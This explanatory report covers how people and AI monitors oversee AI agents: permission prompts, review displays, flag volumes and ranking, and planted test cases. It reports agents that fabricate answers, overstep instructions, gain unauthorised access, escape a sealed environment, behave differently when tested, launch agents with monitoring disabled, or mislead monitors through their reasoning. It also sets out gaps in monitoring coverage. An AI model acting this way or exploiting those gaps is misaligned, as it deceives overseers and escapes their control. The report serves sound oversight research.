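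Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults before the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain part of the rise. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

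### Better displays and false confidence

An agent's trace, the record of its steps, can be too long to read, so designers have tried to summarise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent, run by Microsoft researchers, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

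The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart emphasised the process and hid the details where the agent had gone wrong, which gave people a reason to rely on it too much. Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty.

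Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features into one interface and tested it against the existing display, this time with balanced tasks. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

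One likely reason is that the interface marked a requirement with a green tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. The ticks looked like an independent check, but they repeated the agent's errors. An AI monitor that relied on the agent's description of its own work would have the same weakness.

### Showing what an action would do

Some harmful actions look harmless by themselves. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the permission request shows that the agent is about to break the user's instruction.

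Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a reviewer needs to see. They split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a different display, and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first display showed a plain prompt, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, plus a sentence connecting them, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices, without saying whether the action broke the rules.

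| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Combined statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

The d′ values, calculated from the approval rates, show that reviewers got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and also became a little stricter. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The last two rows are a better test of decision support because they differ only in the software's interpretation. The adjusted difference between them was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the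 interpretation may have made no difference. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 with either display.

All the statements in the experiment were correct. In practice, a monitor would produce them, and that monitor missed about 11% of violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues note that a confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the display is meant to prevent.

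Even with the plain prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that half of the requests were harmful and that reviewing them was the volunteers' only job. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of prompts while writing code, which is closer to real work. Absolute detection rates from experiments full of harmful requests will therefore be too optimistic.

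### Letting software choose the prompts

Software can also reduce the number of requests that people see. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, for the person to decide.

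The first group blocked 59.6% of the overstepping actions and the second blocked 53.9%. People varied so widely that this gap could easily be due to chance. The result is still disappointing, because the model had made the prompts much more informative. In the second group, seven of ten prompts concerned an action that overstepped, compared with seven of 18 in the first. People who understood this should have become more suspicious of each prompt. But the prompts described the actions in the same words in both groups, without a warning or a reason, so participants may not have realised that a prompt was itself a reason for suspicion. The filter did save effort, as the second group reviewed ten prompts instead of 18 and spent slightly less time overall.

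People in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked the least, about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that the assistant asked about. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

"Overstepping" is also a broad definition of harm in this experiment. In each group, between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind.

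### Showing reviewers an AI's findings

The most direct evidence on whether AI help improves human review comes from studies of people checking AI systems' output rather than agents' actions. An early OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), trained models to write criticisms of code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Reviewers who had a model's criticism caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

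Seeing an AI's findings can greatly change a reviewer's answers without making clear whether they have improved. The advertising company Anoki uses AI models to look for mistakes in video adverts made by other models. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 60 of the company's adverts. Reviewers who saw the checking models' findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for two reviewers who couldn't see them. One person reviewed the same adverts with and without the findings. Without them, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, and the typical review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the rate was 61% in the first 20 adverts and 59% in the last 20.

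Alerts that keep a tired reviewer going would be very useful in long sessions of approving an agent's actions, but nobody knows how many of the extra marks reviewers made were correct. In a separate test, people had independently labelled only 46% of the AI's flagged scenes as wrong. Without AI help, those people may have missed some real mistakes, which would make the AI look less accurate than it was. The review page also made it easy to agree with the AI, because one click copied a finding into the reviewer's answer.

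In a larger Google DeepMind experiment with known answers, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked people to judge whether sentences written by AI were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people about 75.1%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. They chose a confidence cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

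On those 280 sentences, people were right 69.3% of the time without help. Of nine ways of showing them the AI's work, only one clearly improved their accuracy. People who saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Compared with people who had no help, they did better when the AI's verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

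People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences because the researchers had chosen ones it was unsure about. By the break-even rule for automated advice, a verdict could still help on cases where the monitor is more reliable. But people are likely to do worse than the monitor on those cases, so there is less reason to ask them.

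Accuracy on all the sentences rose to 91.3% when the people who took over the uncertain ones saw the evidence. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since many of these people had done the task before. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had become more experienced, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided people now gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who were shown the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who worked alone.

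## Dashboards that flag AI activity for human review

AI companies run so many agents that people can't approve each action or check each result. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. AI monitors read the records of this work, and staff see only the few cases left after several rounds of filtering. Much of what hospitals have learned about alerts seems to apply here, but no company has published a test of how well its reviewers judge these cases, with or without the monitor's explanation.

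### From transcript to reviewer

Anthropic checks its agents' work twice. An online monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. In August it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. Offline monitors later scan transcripts of what the agents did and flag any that look harmful. More software then filters out likely false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 cases a week themselves.

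The offline monitors read only part of the AI activity, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report. One monitor reads all the output of common agent systems but not the prompts. A newer one reads both, but covers only 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the 0.2% rate, even a perfect monitor would have a one in 500 chance of seeing any particular incident. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at that rate.

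OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first uses small classifiers to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The second is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and the third is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened and can run code to check it. In sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs.

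OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag. The company can use this sample to estimate how much the first layer misses, just as a hospital can by checking patients who didn't trigger an alert.

Some of OpenAI's flags don't reach a person in time to matter. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts reach staff only during working hours, and that alerts are off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Flags that alert no one could serve as a control group, but nobody is using them that way.

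### How many flags people read

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' figures for the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, a figure from Anthropic's August Risk Report. The monitors flag one to two in every thousand transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same rate and the same figure of 50.

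Pistillo and colleagues infer from these figures that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read about one flag in 2,000 and at most one transcript in a million.

They estimate that 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to people for review, based on a post OpenAI published in March 2026, before it described the four-layer system. That share is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's, but the companies count different things, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI's staff review more carefully. Both figures also leave out the engineers who see some of the agents' work while using them.

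### Why ranking decides what review finds

Suppose a company's agents produce 70 million transcripts a week, 70 of them contain a serious incident (an invented number), and the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including all 70. The monitor has perfect sensitivity and 99.86% specificity, far better than hospital alerts achieve, but its positive predictive value is only 0.07%, or about one real incident per 1,430 flags.

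Reviewers who read 50 of these flags a week, chosen at random, would find one incident every 29 weeks on average. About 2,000 incidents would have happened in that time. What reviewers find depends almost entirely on the software that chooses the 50 flags.

The table shows how many incidents would be among the 50 highest-ranked flags, depending on how well the ranking separates incidents from false alarms.

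| d′ of the ranking | Incidents among the 50 | Share of the 70 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.035 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 9% |
| 3 | 23 | 32% |
| Perfect | 50 | 71% |

Reviewers who choose cases with a mediocre ranking (d′ of 1) find over 20 times as many incidents as those who choose at random. But even a ranking with a d′ of 3 leaves two thirds of the incidents unread. These figures assume that scores follow a normal curve out to the extremes. Real logs probably contain more harmless cases that look alarming than that curve predicts, which would push true incidents further down the list.

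Grouping similar incidents can help reviewers as much as ranking them. If the 70 incidents were seven problems repeated ten times each, reviewers would need to read only one example of each problem.

It isn't clear how good the real rankings are. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising step or its human review. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of cases where an agent cheated on its task, but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only about 40% of alarms were correct. That share would be lower on ordinary traffic, which must contain far less cheating than the test did.

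### What carries over from hospitals

Direct evidence suggests that serious incidents are rare, at least in some traffic. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which later turned out to contain a fourth incident.

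The base rate can also be much higher. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. Agents acted against real targets in ten of those runs, according to ai.rud.is. A flag from a test like that deserves far more of a reviewer's time than the same flag on routine coding.

**Staff time sets the thresholds.** This is the best-supported similarity, since 50 cases out of 100,000 flags can only reflect a limit on what people can read. Diario TI also lists false alarms among the limits on OpenAI's alerts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way groups of agents can fail, but as a risk to plan for, not a measured result.

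A serious incident could produce a flood of flags, like the alarms at the Milford Haven refinery. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. The company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but they would be new to the work.

The evidence on fading attention comes from a related task, Anthropic's test of permission prompts, and the testers weren't specialist reviewers. A team that reads 50 cases a week is unlikely to suffer the alarm fatigue found on hospital wards. But because nearly all its cases are harmless, it could still come to expect harmless ones and become less attentive.

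Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the skills people need for oversight also weaken with long use of AI. Their evidence comes mostly from other tasks, such as essay writing, so it applies to reviewers of flagged transcripts only by analogy.

People don't always respond well to a problem they have recognised. In INFANT, staff often recognised an abnormal trace and then made poor decisions. Something similar has happened at least once with an AI agent. Within 15 minutes, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent that was reaching the internet from a sealed environment. A person began to review the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. One published case can't show how often this happens.

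People also often see the flag too late to act. Anthropic reports that its staff almost always review a case within a week of the transcript. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's monitoring in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's report alone, and the company could have vetoed publication. According to Diario TI, they criticised the delay in human review and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards.

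### Where AI monitoring differs

**The truth often stays unknown.** A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had sepsis, even if experts disagree about the definition. With AI agents, reviewers often need to know why an agent did something. ai.rud.is describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster at Anthropic. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the agent was outside the monitoring system and left no record there.

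Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million coding tasks and reported that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or an overeager agent, not hostile intent. Reviewers have to infer the cause from a transcript. Fetal heart monitoring has the same problem when a quick delivery prevents the harm, because clinicians then have to infer whether the warning was correct. This evidence supports the view that the two kinds of monitoring differ in degree.

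Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude models, so the monitor may share the agent's blind spots. This is a reasonable inference, but AI companies have published little evidence for it.

There is better evidence that an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Diario TI reports that in one incident with Claude Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A human reviewer who reads a summary based on the same reasoning could be misled in the same way, as people who trusted green ticks were in Microsoft's study of a web agent.

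**An agent may behave differently when it is being monitored.** Pistillo and colleagues cite several studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, and an OpenAI report of agents that launched other agents with monitoring disabled. This has no parallel in patient monitoring, where a sepsis threshold becomes less accurate because the patients change, not because sepsis adapts to the alert.

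This is also a reason not to use a monitor's flags in training, since a model could learn to avoid being flagged without stopping the behaviour. Diario TI reports that Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor that searches its training data for cheating.

**An unneeded pause of an AI agent usually does much less harm than an unneeded caesarean.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By the cost rule, a response that does little harm when unneeded justifies a low threshold. In the assumed case, though, so few flags are real that pausing every flagged agent would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 1,400 times as bad as an unneeded pause.

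Pausing AI activity can be disruptive. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. The monitor also runs after the agent acts, so the harmful action may already be complete. After the incident in which an agent reached the internet, OpenAI paused part of the training of its most advanced models while it improved their containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The companies have shown that they can stop agents quickly, but they haven't published how much disruption this causes.

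A company can test its reviewers by putting fake incidents into their queue at any time, as Anthropic essentially did in its test of permission prompts. A hospital can't test its nurses the same way, because it would have to give patients sepsis. Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' transcripts to test the monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people who read the monitors' flags.

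### Quotas, risk tiers and planted cases

A review quota, which limits how many cases one person reads in a session, makes sense for users who approve an agent's actions all day. It would do little for a team that shares 50 cases a week, because that team reads too few. If the ranking in the assumed case had a d′ of 2, reading 500 flags instead of 50 would raise the number of incidents found from about six to about 19. The extra work is probably worthwhile if the incidents are serious.

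Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. They base these proposals on research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has tested them on the staff who review AI agents.

Companies already use risk tiers to decide how much traffic to monitor. Anthropic's experience shows the weakness of this approach, because the worst incidents happened in a tier it hardly sampled. The lowest tier needs a random check, like OpenAI's 5% sample, or the company can't discover that it has put something dangerous there.

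Planted cases look the most useful of the three, and other industries have long relied on them. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans that staff check on duty. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

If a tenth of the 50 weekly cases were planted, reviewers would judge about 260 planted cases in a year. If they caught 80% of them, the company would know the reviewers' true rate was between about 75% and 85%. After one month the range would be 62% to 98%, too wide to be much use. The planted cases would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, since they would no longer go months without seeing what looks like a real incident.

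If the company places a fake incident straight into the review queue, it tests only the reviewers. If it hides the incident among the agents' ordinary activity, it tests the whole process from flagging to review, but it would need many more fake incidents because most may never reach a person. Either way, the results will probably be too optimistic, because reviewers who suspect a test pay closer attention, and invented incidents may be easier to recognise than real ones.

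### Rules on human oversight

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act as requiring that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. But the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias alone is weak protection against it. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at each decision.

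The Act's 2024 text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provision fits hospital software better than the dashboards described here, because an AI company's own coding agents aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

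Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to develop a standard for reporting results. Companies would report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers, as well as the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In OpenAI's incident, these times would have shown that most of the delay came after human review had begun.

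### A trial of the monitor's explanation

A company could test directly whether a monitor's explanation improves its reviewers' judgement. It would continue to review its 50 highest-ranked flags as usual, and randomly assign a sample of the others to three groups:

- **Silent flags.** The system records the flag and nobody reviews it.
- **Review without the explanation.** A person sees that the monitor flagged the transcript, reads it and decides whether to act.
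- **Review with the explanation.** A person sees the same transcript together with the monitor's reasons and verdict.

The silent group raises fewer ethical problems here than it would on a hospital ward, because nobody reads these flags now. Comparing it with the two reviewed groups would show whether review changes what happens afterwards, such as how long a harmful run continues. Comparing the reviewed groups with each other would show what the explanation adds.

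Real incidents are too rare for the trial to show whether review reduces serious harm. In the assumed case, 0.07% of flags are real. If review halved the share of flags that led to serious harm, the trial would need about 67,000 flags in each group to detect the difference, and reading that many at 50 a week would take 26 years. The company could instead count less serious events, such as actions the user hadn't authorised, and use planted cases to measure judgement.

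Planted cases make the trial much smaller. Suppose the explanation raises the share of planted incidents that reviewers catch from 50% to 65%, and also raises false accusations from 10% to 15%. Detecting both changes would take about 170 planted incidents and 680 harmless cases in each reviewed group. That is 1,700 reviews in total, or 34 weeks at the current pace. One case in five would then be an incident that reviewers couldn't tell from a real one. That rate is far higher than in practice and would probably make them more vigilant. If only one case in 50 were planted, each group would need about 8,500 reviews.

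Some of the explanations should be wrong, at the same rate as the monitor's are in practice. Otherwise the trial would measure only the benefit of good advice and miss automation bias. In an Anthropic experiment that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly told people's AI agents to favour one option, and people chose it 86% of the time, though some would have chosen it anyway. A fourth group could see the evidence that the monitor found without its verdict. In Google DeepMind's first fact-checking experiment, showing evidence alone was the only display that clearly helped.

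Transcripts also suit this comparison better than patients do, because the company can give the same transcript to different reviewers, some with the explanation and some without, so that the cases don't differ between groups. Reviewers could still learn from the explanations, as nurses can from alerts, so the company should randomly assign each reviewer to one group.
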